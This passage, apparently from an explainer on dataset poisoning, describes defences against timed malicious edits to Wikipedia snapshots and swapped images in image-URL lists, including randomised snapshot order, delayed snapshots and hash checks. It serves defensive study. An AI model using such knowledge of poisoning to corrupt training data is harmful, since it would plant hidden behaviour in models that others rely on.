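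Because the clean versions usually exist, the defences can be simple. Carlini and colleagues estimated that saving Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 per cent of them from a randomly timed edit. Another option is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. For image lists, the publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each file, and users can discard anything that doesn't match. The hash check blocks the attack but also rejects pictures that have only been resized. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals.
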